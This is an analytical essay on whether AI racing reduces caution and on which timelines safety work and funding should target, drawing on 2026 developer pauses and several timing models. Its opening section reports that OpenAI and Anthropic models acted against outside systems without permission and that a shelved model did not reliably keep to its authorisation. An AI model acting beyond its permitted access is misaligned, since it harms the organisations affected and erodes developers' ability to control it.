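*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety. It paused again in September. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company used this second pause to strengthen its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break through them. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October.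 In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic also slowed some of its work. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. It had dropped its promise to pause six months earlier, so the change in its written policy was a poor guide to what it would do. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

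These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition makes caution impossible. They are much weaker evidence on whether competition reduces caution, because other pressures favoured caution at the same time. During 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed security incidents in which their models had acted against outside systems without permission, and pausing after such an incident can be more profitable than continuing.

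Liability gives OpenAI one reason to be careful. The Straits Times reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. Any of them might have grounds for complaint. OpenAI also has to satisfy its customers. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to follow instructions, so buyers would notice and punish the fault that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk might therefore have shelved the model too. Shelving it also stopped only the public release, which by itself doesn't prevent a developer from using a model in its own research.

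Meta's delay is harder to interpret. Zuckerberg mentioned it while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and an example of a company restraining itself supports that position. Safety may have been the main reason for the delay, but a company can also describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know what Meta found in the model, what it changed and how long this took.

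For Anthropic, the incidents are the most obvious explanation. A company whose training has just produced dangerous behaviour has to find the cause before it can confidently sell the resulting model. The several weeks Anthropic gave up also roughly overlapped with OpenAI's first pause, so neither company stopped while the other continued at full speed. It isn't public whether either company took this into account.

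The length of the pauses is more informative than the fact that they happened. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, and the September pause ended within two weeks of the incident that caused it. A developer with a lead of a few months can pause that briefly and stay ahead, so short pauses are what the racing models would predict. Strong evidence against the theory would be a developer accepting a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it.

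There is some reason to think that a developer under less pressure would have waited longer before resuming training. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. A developer with no rivals could have waited for outside confirmation with little to lose. But it might also have decided that its own checks were good enough, so the episode is not conclusive.

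The incidents are also ambiguous. Haste may have weakened the companies' defences, but containing capable AI agents is a new and difficult problem, and an unhurried company might have made similar mistakes. The public record doesn't show which precautions the companies considered and rejected for lack of time.

### What would an unhurried field do?

The evidence that rivalry makes people work faster is strong, at least in science, where Hill and Stein found this in both their records and their survey. The evidence that it lowers the quality of their work is moderately strong for science and mixed for hospitals. For AI developers, there is good evidence only that companies consider their rivals when deciding what to promise. The evidence on whether rivalry has made their systems less safe is weak, since nobody has measured the safety of the same company with and without a rival. Rivalry is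 still more likely than not to make AI systems less safe, as the theory predicts, particularly for dangers that customers can't see.

This leaves open how a field without a race would behave. The structural-genomics groups are the closest example, and they only partly support the hope that researchers take more care when they aren't racing. These groups spent nearly two months longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on the promising ones. But the quality of the groups' work also fell as the proteins became more promising, by about a quarter of a standard deviation between the same two points in the ranking. Some rivalry may have remained, or the promising proteins may have been harder in ways that Hill and Stein couldn't measure.

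These groups also had public money and instructions to produce structures that other scientists could use. An AI company that lost its rivals would gain time, but not necessarily a similar mission. It could spend the time on testing, or it could add features, cut costs and release the model when investors wanted revenue.

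## Does safety work achieve more when timelines are long or short?

More time and less rivalry probably make the world safer, but they don't necessarily make safety work more useful. One more research programme adds little if AI would go well without it or if almost nothing could make AI go well.

### The success curve

Whether the arrival of powerful AI goes well depends on factors such as the quality of alignment research, the care developers take and how hard alignment turns out to be. People often picture the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises as these conditions improve. A slight improvement raises the chance a lot in the middle of the curve, but barely changes it when conditions are terrible or already very good.

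The usual version is the logistic curve, on which a given amount of effort always adds the same amount to the log-odds of success. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4. A research programme that adds 0.2 to the log-odds, for example, multiplies the odds by about 1.22.

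| Chance of success without the programme | Chance with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 12% | 2 |
| 50% | 55% | 5 |
| 95% | 95.9% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.2 |

A long timeline without a race can therefore make safety work either more or less valuable. For example, if it raises the chance of success from 10% to 50%, the same safety programme does two and a half times as much good. If it raises the chance from 50% to 95%, the programme loses more than four-fifths of its value. Gan's model resembles the second case, since better safety research removed far more risk when the laboratories were racing than when they followed a common rule.

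This explains why pessimists tend to favour planning for long timelines and optimists for short ones, although both think time helps. A pessimist might put the chance of success at 2% if powerful AI arrives in two years and 30% if it takes twenty. The programme then adds 0.4 percentage points on the short timeline and 4.4 on the long one. For an optimist who puts those chances at 70% and 97%, it adds 4.0 and 0.5 points. The pessimist should therefore plan for the long timeline unless it is less than about a tenth as likely as the short one, and the optimist should plan for the short timeline unless it is less than about an eighth as likely as the long one.

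In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney calls the optimist's approach "firefighting". If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in unusually short timelines, so people who want to prevent it should prepare for those. He calls the pessimist's approach "playing to your outs", a card-game phrase for planning around the few draws that could still win a losing game. If catastrophe is very likely, the worlds that survive are mostly ones where AI took a long time, so the pessimist plans for those.

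Both habits follow from the logistic curve. If the chance of success is *p*, a small effort raises it by roughly the size of the effort times *p*(1 − *p*). For a pessimist, 1 − *p* is close to 1 on every timeline, so the gain is proportional to the chance of success, and effort should go to the timelines that contain most of the successes. For an optimist, *p* is close to 1, so the gain is proportional to the chance of failure, which favours the timelines that contain most of the failures. Dalrymple's 5–8% risk of extinction would put him near the top of the curve, while Yudkowsky and Soares are near the bottom.

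The curve is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. It also assumes that a year of one person's work adds the same amount to the log-odds on every timeline. That could easily be wrong, because a year of work is a larger share of the total when fewer people have time to contribute.

### Only people working now can prepare for an early arrival

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled two scenarios, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of the time of writing and one in which it arrives 20 to 70 years after. Almost everyone then agreed that the later arrival was much more likely. He argued that the early one might still deserve more attention, because only people working at the time could prepare for it, while many others would get the chance to work on a late arrival.

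The argument depends on diminishing returns. Researchers have so little idea how hard AI safety is that the work required could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt suggests that each doubling of the total work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose a doubling adds ten percentage points, and the field will put in 1,000 researcher-years if AI arrives early but 10,000 if it arrives late. Adding ten points would take another 1,000 researcher-years in the early scenario and another 10,000 in the late one, so an extra researcher-year is worth about ten times as much if AI arrives early.

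Cotton-Barratt then compares the value of work on an early arrival, *S*, with the value of work on a late one, *L*:

*v*(*S*) / *v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total work that people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. He asked colleagues at the institute for estimates. Their median answers made an early arrival 0.22 times as likely as a late one. Today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to an early arrival, because researchers can foresee it more clearly. A late arrival would receive ten times as much total work. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3.3, so extra work on an early arrival would be about three times as valuable.

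This version assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried nearly the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially because every contribution attracts more. Adding 1% to all the work so far then leaves the total 1% higher from that point on, whenever AI arrives. The same amount of work therefore adds more to a problem that has received less, and his colleagues' median estimate was that the late problem had already received three times as much work as the early one. Under this second assumption the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on a late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

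In both versions, safety work has more leverage in the early scenario, 15 times as much in the first and 3 times as much in the second. The versions differ on whether this makes up for the early scenario's lower probability. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following five decades would favour the early scenario in both versions if the other estimates still held, but they may not, because the field is far larger than it was in 2015.

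The estimates were also very uncertain. Multiplying everyone's lowest answers in the first version gives 0.12, and multiplying everyone's highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt took the results as weak support for putting more effort into early scenarios. He was more confident that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an excellent opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other.

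Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that his assumption about doublings matters a lot, and a committed pessimist won't share it. If the work takes at least 25 years, as in Soares's illustrative numbers, extra work on a five-year timeline achieves nothing, however few people are doing it. Cotton-Barratt's formula is for people who have very little idea how hard the problem is, and he says anyone with a better idea should model the difficulty directly.

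He also suspected that people avoid early scenarios for a bad reason, the fear of looking silly. If someone correctly gives an early arrival a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it, the work will almost certainly look like a waste afterwards. That fear has probably weakened since 2015, now that several well-known forecasters expect transformative AI within a few years.

### Forethought's three scenarios

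Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the future that follows is good, and how good it is may depend on when AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt's model leaves this out, but Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider it in a Forethought note of January 2026. They compare three scenarios, in which AI can do all AI research and development by itself by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI. Capabilities then rise quickly, mostly through better software, and one company or government could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Governments and most industries have made little use of AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. The AI safety community is rich because of its investments in AI companies, but it probably can't spend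 most of that money effectively in time.

By 2035, AI at least as good as today's will have had a decade to spread through the economy. The United States will probably still lead in AI, though China has a substantial chance of being ahead, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to be in front. The safety community will have had twenty years to learn and save money, but may have few good ways to spend it if the field is crowded or the important work has moved to China.

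Taylor and MacAskill expect that the later full automation comes, the slower progress will be afterwards. If each improvement in AI is hard to make, full automation takes longer to reach and AI also improves more slowly after it. Slower progress gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI to solve problems. However, a long wait might instead leave an overhang of unused computing power that lets capabilities jump when somebody finds the missing idea.

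The note treats work against AI takeover separately from work on how good the future is without one:

- The value of work against takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves much less if a handful of people then seize control of the world.
- The value of work on the future, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. A takeover would make the improvement worthless.

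### How good would the future be?

To compare the scenarios, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without a takeover. They assumed that what matters is the chance of a near-best future, and that reaching one requires four things. First, no group of fewer than 20 people must end up controlling almost all the world's resources. Second, the world must avoid other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and great-power war. Third, enough people must start with values that would lead somewhere very good after sufficient reflection. Fourth, those people must reflect well, without fixing their values too early, and reach bargains with people who want different things.

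Each percentage in the table assumes that there is no takeover and that everything in the rows above it has gone right.

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
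| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The bottom row is the product of the four above it, although Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. MacAskill's figures are much lower, mainly because he takes seriously the view that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies have good enough values. His lower figures make little difference to the comparison, which depends on the ratios between scenarios.

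Both authors think the future is most valuable if full automation comes in 2035. Taylor's reasoning about power shows why the middle date might do best. In the 2027 scenario, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and puts the risk of a coup at 22% if it does, which adds about 19 percentage points of risk. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining the advantage, with a risk of extreme concentration of power of about 50% if it does, which adds another 5 points. By 2045, the American contribution falls to about 2 points and the Chinese contribution rises to 25. The American contribution falls because coups are harder in a better-prepared world and American dominance is less likely.

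Most of 2035's advantage, though, comes from the rows on values and reflection rather than from that calculation. If those two rows were the same in every scenario, 2035 would beat 2027 by only about 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor and MacAskill also had the least basis for their numbers in those rows. Taylor calls hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he feels particularly unconfident about the last row. Anyone who thinks that a decent but imperfect future has most of the value of a near-best one would also find less difference between the dates.

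### Why different people get different answers

Taylor's value for 2035 is 29% higher than her value for 2027, so someone working against takeover has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce the risk by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 scenario. On MacAskill's figures, they would need to reduce it by at least 54% more. A researcher who could remove one percentage point of risk in the 2035 scenario would need to remove about 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's estimates, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. Choosing the 2045 scenario over the 2035 one requires a reduction 93% larger on Taylor's published figures, or about 75% larger with the multiplication corrected, and 58% larger on MacAskill's.

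Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly pass the test for 2027. If AI arrives that soon, skilled people will be scarce because there is no time to train others. There will also be more risk to remove, and governments and other funders will have had less chance to deal with it.

Funders face nearly the opposite situation. Spending tens of billions of dollars well in two years is hard, because new organisations will have barely opened and new researchers will still be learning. More time allows funders to build up gradually. Slower progress after automation could also give them a long period in which AI systems do research at about human level and remain under control. Running a thousand more of these systems mostly requires paying for computing power. For funders, the note therefore favours scenarios close to 2035.

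People who work on how good the future is should look further ahead, towards 2045. Taylor and MacAskill think a takeover is less likely on longer timelines, so improvements to the future are less likely to be wasted. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2045 one, an improvement in 2027 would have to be 50% larger to be worth as much as one in 2045. They don't know whether bigger improvements are possible on long or short timelines. By 2045, people would understand the problems better and have more money, but they might have lost their influence over whoever was building the AI.

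Which scenario direct workers should prepare for depends on where the world is on the success curve. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in the 2027 scenario and 75% in the 2035 one. The programme worth 0.2 in log-odds then removes 4.7 percentage points of risk in 2027 and 3.6 in 2035. The 2027 figure is 32% higher, which just passes Taylor's threshold but falls well short of MacAskill's. If the chances are 10% and 30% instead, the programme removes less than half as much risk in 2027 as in 2035, and meets neither threshold. A pessimist could therefore accept every estimate in the table and still tell direct workers to prepare for 2035. Extra leverage from neglectedness would increase the risk reduction in 2027, but it would have to more than double it to change that advice.

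Taylor and MacAskill published the note as rough research, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the 2027 future look best. Before doing the calculation, they thought the future would probably be better on longer timelines because short ones seem so chaotic. They now find this far from obvious, mainly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes as timelines lengthen. Their main point is that the calculation should include how good the future would be if humanity survives.

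The 2027 scenario is also closer than it was in January. It was then almost two years away, at the near end of the two-to-ten-year range in which they think work against takeover has the most leverage. By November, when Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, the end of that year was little more than thirteen months away. The higher probability is a reason to prepare for this scenario, but people now have less time to achieve anything if it happens. An experienced researcher already inside a leading company may still have a lot of leverage in it, while someone starting to retrain may have almost none.

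### The case for short timelines

The most detailed recent argument for concentrating on short timelines was a reply to Ord (2026), who doubts them. His *Broad Timelines* argues that experts disagree so much that people should plan for a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He recommends hedging against an early arrival, but thinks people who work on AI risk already do this heavily and may even be betting on it. He suspects they undervalue work that needs five years or more to produce results.

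Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay in a comment but thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. On top of these odds, he argued that short timelines have more leverage, for several reasons:

- Fewer people are working on them, which is Cotton-Barratt's argument from neglectedness.
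- Less will have changed before AI arrives, so people can aim their work more precisely.
- Short timelines are riskier, and he thinks most work achieves more in riskier worlds.
- People think more clearly about events that feel close and concrete.

Greenblatt says his point about riskier worlds depends on his views about the level of risk, as the success curve suggests. The point holds for someone who thinks a short timeline leaves a reasonable chance of success, but not for someone who thinks it leaves almost none.

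The argument from predictability is stronger than it was in 2015. If transformative AI arrives in three years, its developer will probably be one of a few well-known companies, using methods that researchers can already study. An answer to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 LessWrong question, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, noted that those companies employ some people who are concerned about safety. A later system might come from a less sympathetic company or a government, where those people would have much less influence.

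But predictability helps little when people can foresee that a government will ignore them. Delaney points out that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety rules has a reason to plan for a later administration. Many people in the field are also young and will have more influence in ten years than they do now.

### How much extra weight?

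*Timelines to what?* (2026), a post from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, tries to quantify Greenblatt's reasons. It starts with a rough distribution, which Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, for when the most important decisions about AI will be made. Those decisions can come before or after any particular system exists. The post then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third.

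| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The multipliers reverse the ranking of the first and last periods. They also change the post's answer on whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. The degree looks worthwhile until the multipliers are applied, when it looks like a mistake.

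The post admits that the multipliers may be completely wrong. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. With multipliers of 1.5 and two-thirds, the share before 2029 would be 24% instead of 44%. The post's dates and arguments about leverage also come largely from Greenblatt, so it isn't independent support for his conclusion.

Delaney holds a milder version of the same view. He finds the reasons for short timelines a bit stronger and suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is about three years from March 2026 on Greenblatt's forecast, and probably seven or eight on Ord's, which includes a 20% chance within five years.

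### Are short timelines still neglected?

Ord accepts some of Greenblatt's reasons. In an interview with Wiblin (2026) for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. But he rejects general advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He would prefer people to specialise in different timelines so that the field covers the whole range.

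Greenblatt's advice is for most people, and the first reason for it weakens as more of them follow it. In Cotton-Barratt's model, each extra person who prepares for an early arrival makes the next one less useful. Preparing for an early arrival would still keep some advantage, because a field with three years will always do less work in total than the same field with thirty. But that advantage could shrink a lot if most of today's researchers already assume an early arrival.

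Nobody seems to have counted how many safety researchers are preparing for short timelines and how many for long ones. Ord thinks the field leans towards short timelines but says it is hard to know everything people are working on. The Coefficient Giving post suggests the current allocation may be close to its weighted figures, and Delaney lists the question as one worth analysing. Neglectedness is one of the main reasons to favour short timelines, so a good survey of what researchers are preparing for could change the answer more than refining the models further.

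One reader of Ord's essay argued that the field does not hedge well against AI arriving early, even if many people are trying to. In this reader's view, too many of them work on alignment, which is less likely to succeed in time if timelines are short, and too few work on slowing AI down. This assumes a low position on the success curve, where extra research does little and extra time could do a lot.

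Another objection comes from a sceptic commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines*, who wrote that Anthropic and others use the possibility that powerful AI will arrive early to justify building more powerful systems themselves, which brings that arrival closer. Someone replied that AI companies would build these systems whatever justifications they had. The sceptic answered that people still choose to work for those companies, and that others fund them in the hope of reducing risk. Safety work could still have more leverage if timelines are short, but people who join a developer for that reason have to subtract any harm they do by shortening the timeline.

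Last, Greenblatt argues that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. Delaney adds that people who prepare for AI to arrive early can change their plans if it doesn't, but people who prepare for it to arrive late may not have time to. That is a good reason to put work for short timelines first, except where work for long timelines needs so many years that it also has to start now.

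## If timelines are long, should safety work be done now or later?

Someone who expects transformative AI in thirty years could start safety research today, or could spend the first twenty years recruiting people and saving money and leave the research for the last ten. The second plan might well produce more, because a larger field would be working on systems it could examine. But if transformative AI arrived in year fifteen, there would be hardly any research to use. A long timeline can therefore make safety work more valuable in total and still be a reason to postpone much of it.

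### Ord's case for postponing research

People see distant dangers less clearly than near ones, a problem Ord (2014) calls nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another danger was larger, that a different part of AI safety mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulating AI research would have achieved more. In any of these cases, she would have done more good by waiting until she knew. Events since 2014 support him to some extent. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not yet exist, so nobody could study the systems that now take up much of alignment researchers' time.

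Ord gives four reasons to do other kinds of work early:

- Course setting means working out whether a field is heading in the right direction. An early correction improves more years of later work.
- Self-improvement includes training, better organisation and political influence. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near its end.
- Growth means using today's resources to have more later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, and Ord thinks an early hour of recruiting could bring in a hundred hours of later work.
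- Serial depth is Ord's term for the need for serial time, and it is the reason he is least certain about. The business examples he knows suggest a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than the 25 years in Soares's example.

He finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that recruiting or course setting now could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses use the same baseline, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth a hundred hours of technical research that year.

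When Ord wrote, a survey of 174 experts had put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. He suggested that with 25 to 35 years available, the best career advice might change over time, from recruiting and course setting, to building flexible resources such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, gives the subject academic credibility or helps attract people. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

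### Was the advice right?

One early commenter thought Ord undervalued research as a way of recruiting, because doing interesting research, instead of only talking about it, attracts people who want to do research rather than talk. The commenter added that hands-on work teaches things that planning can't, and that a movement might break up before it started the research. Ord's exceptions already cover the first two points, but the risk of a break-up is a stronger objection, because research postponed for twenty years relies on people who may have lost interest by then or never joined.

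Another commenter argued from neglectedness that if AI arrives early, someone working now does a larger share of all safety work. Someone replied that early researchers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones to their successors, so the gain cancels out. That is true only if AI arrives late enough for the successors to do their work. Otherwise, nobody else will have solved the easy problems.

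In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again and asked readers whether the community should have invested more in its own growth over the past decade and less in research. One reader leaned towards yes, because the community still lacked the talent and power needed for large problems and had several times taken resources away from things that were helping it grow. But the reader was not confident, because the decade had been a marked success. Another said they based their answer mainly on a belief that people with short timelines had too much influence on the discussion. These comments are weak evidence, because they are few and come from members of the community in question, and nobody can observe how the decade would have gone with more investment in growth.

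The dates are a more serious problem for Ord's advice. He recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade", which ended in 2024, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, humans will have had about three years for that research. Growth also needs time to make a large difference. A field that grows by 20% a year is 38 times as large after twenty years but only 44% larger after two, so the case for growing first depends on being fairly confident that the timeline is long.

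### A model of when to spend the money

Donors face the same choice between using their resources now and letting them grow. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence over AI developers, through personal connections or government policy, and invests the rest.

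The model has three main equations, in which *M* is money, *R* is research and *I* is influence. Spending on research is *x* and spending on influence is *y*, both in millions of dollars a year. Most of the numbers below are Cook's best guesses.

Yearly change in money = *rM* − *x* − *y*

Yearly change in research = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

Yearly change in influence = *c* · *y*^0.2 · *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

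The return on money, *r*, starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending produce steeply diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research budget yields only 23% more research. These diminishing returns are the main reason not to save everything for a final rush, since spreading $100 million of research spending over two years instead of one buys about 60% more research.

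Research loses about 3% of its value each year as AI changes. Influence decays much faster, with a half-life of less than three years, because today's leading developers may fall behind. Influence is cheaper to gain for those who already have some (the *I*^0.3 term), but it becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The competition factor, *c*, falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually to 0.02, when the same influence costs fifty times as much as it did in 2015.

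Research and influence together determine preparedness, *S*. They can partly replace each other, but a lot of one doesn't fully make up for a lack of the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, the chance that it goes well follows the S-shaped success curve:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

Here *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it weights the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives then. It also discounts later successes by 2% a year, partly because another catastrophe might happen first.

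The table shows the average share of its money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. It also shows the minimum gain in the chance of success compared with spending 4% every year, half on research and half on influence. The gains are relative, so a 39% gain would raise a 20% chance to about 28%.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
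|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | Spend 25%, gain 38% | Spend 18%, gain 18% | Spend 15%, gain 12% |
| 10% (medium) | Spend 30%, gain 39% | Spend 12%, gain 15% | Spend 10%, gain 12% |
| 4% (hard) | Spend 35%, gain 12% | Spend 6–8%, gain 6% | Spend 5–9%, gain 2% |

The bottom row gives ranges because Cook and Corlouer report different figures in different places. They conclude that funders should have been spending at least 5% of their money each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when they were actually spending at most 3%. The best spending schedule usually improves the chance of success by 5–15% compared with spending only the investment returns.

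Longer timelines favour slower spending at every level of difficulty, especially when the problem is hard. Near the bottom of the success curve, a small improvement barely raises the chance of success, so a funder with decades can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part. Cook and Corlouer find that saving for the unlikely case that AGI comes late is only occasionally the best plan for a funder with a short timeline and a very hard problem. In one example where it is best, the median arrival is 2030 and the chance of success if AGI arrived at once is only 0.1%, but the plan works only if influence will stay affordable or isn't very important.

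Even a funder who expects AGI around 2050 should sometimes spend heavily on influence now, if research can't replace it and it will soon become much more expensive or decay quickly. A race could have this effect, as companies and governments with far larger budgets compete to shape what developers do. The funder might still be able to delay spending on research.

### How far to trust the numbers

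The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he replaced single guesses with ranges, the best fixed spending rate was only 4–6% a year. When he allowed the rate to change once, he found that the funder should spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He ran few simulations, but the result is much better evidence for spending moderately faster than in 2022 than for spending at a rate of 35%.

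Cook and Corlouer say the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines, is that it counts only research the funder pays for. If universities and AI companies would solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, though delay is one of the main things influence might achieve.

A commenter who had built his own model of the problem objected that funders don't act as one. Each has to consider what the others will do, so the problem is a game. For example, a patient donor who expects an impatient one to pay for all the urgent projects can save more, but if everyone reasons that way, the urgent projects may get no money. Cook replied that treating AI safety funders as one is a reasonable approximation because they share a goal, and guessed that their work doesn't much change how AI companies behave. But funders who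 share a goal can still have different timelines, and in Gan's model the laboratories respond to better safety research by going faster.

The same commenter thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One mistake involves what Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, a late warning that AGI is about to arrive, after which the funder can quickly spend more. They lower the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 after the warning because they expect last-minute money to achieve less. But the effect of lowering it depends on the unit of money. If the model counts in millions, $100 million buys 4.0 units of research before the warning and 1.3 after it. If it counts in billions, the same sum buys 0.5 units before and 0.9 after, so late spending appears more productive.

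Cook pointed out that the main results include no late spending and that the model's units are millions. The criticism still casts doubt on two of the paper's other findings, that a six-month warning would improve the chance of success by 36% and a one-year warning by 56%. Cook and Corlouer also found that expecting a warning makes it better to spend faster beforehand, but Cook later wrote that leaving warnings out would probably raise the recommended rate. These claims conflict, so it is safest not to conclude whether expecting a warning favours faster or slower spending beforehand.

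### Which inputs are out of date?

Cook and Corlouer's October 2022 estimate of the $32.3 billion available to effective altruist causes included $17 billion of Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks later. Without his money, the growth behind their 20% return would have been around 6% or 7% a year. At a 5% return, they found that the funder should spend more slowly than at 20%, though still faster than funders were spending at the time. In their model, halving the money for AI safety cuts the chance of success from 32% to 22%. The field may since have more than replaced the loss through its investments in AI companies. With ten times the original money, the chance would rise to 67% and the funder should spend much faster.

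Timelines have shortened too. In October 2022 the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2040, and the shortest timeline in Cook and Corlouer's table had a median of 2030. The Metaculus median is now November 2030, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research before then. The table's 2030 column assumes eight years until the median date, but only about four remain. On its own, this favours spending faster than the column suggests.

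AI systems that do research could change the answer more than either of these. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the money spent on research after a warning yields less than 4% more research. That assumption made sense if the final months depended on a few experts inside one company. But the agents that Chen and colleagues tested were cheap to run, so a funder near the end might get a lot of alignment research by paying for computing power. If such systems can do the most important work, and developers let outsiders use them, funders should keep more money in reserve than the original model implies. If they are reliable only where people can already measure success, a dollar spent early on human research could still be worth more.

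### Long-lived and short-lived work

Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to Ord's argument, because it replaces research and influence with two kinds of effort. One builds capacity, such as skills, trust and money, which grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. The other, which they call crunching, uses up capacity on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value, such as implementing safety ideas in current systems. With a median arrival of 2040 or 2050, the community should at first spend no more than about 3% of its capacity on crunching each year. With a median of 2030, it should spend 5–10%.

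This supports Ord's advice to build capacity first, assuming that capacity grows quickly and direct work soon goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer warn that the result is sensitive to the chance of AGI arriving in the next few years. Their curve for the arrival date starts at zero and gives those years very little weight, so anyone who takes an early arrival seriously should start crunching sooner.

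### How much is it worth to know the timeline?

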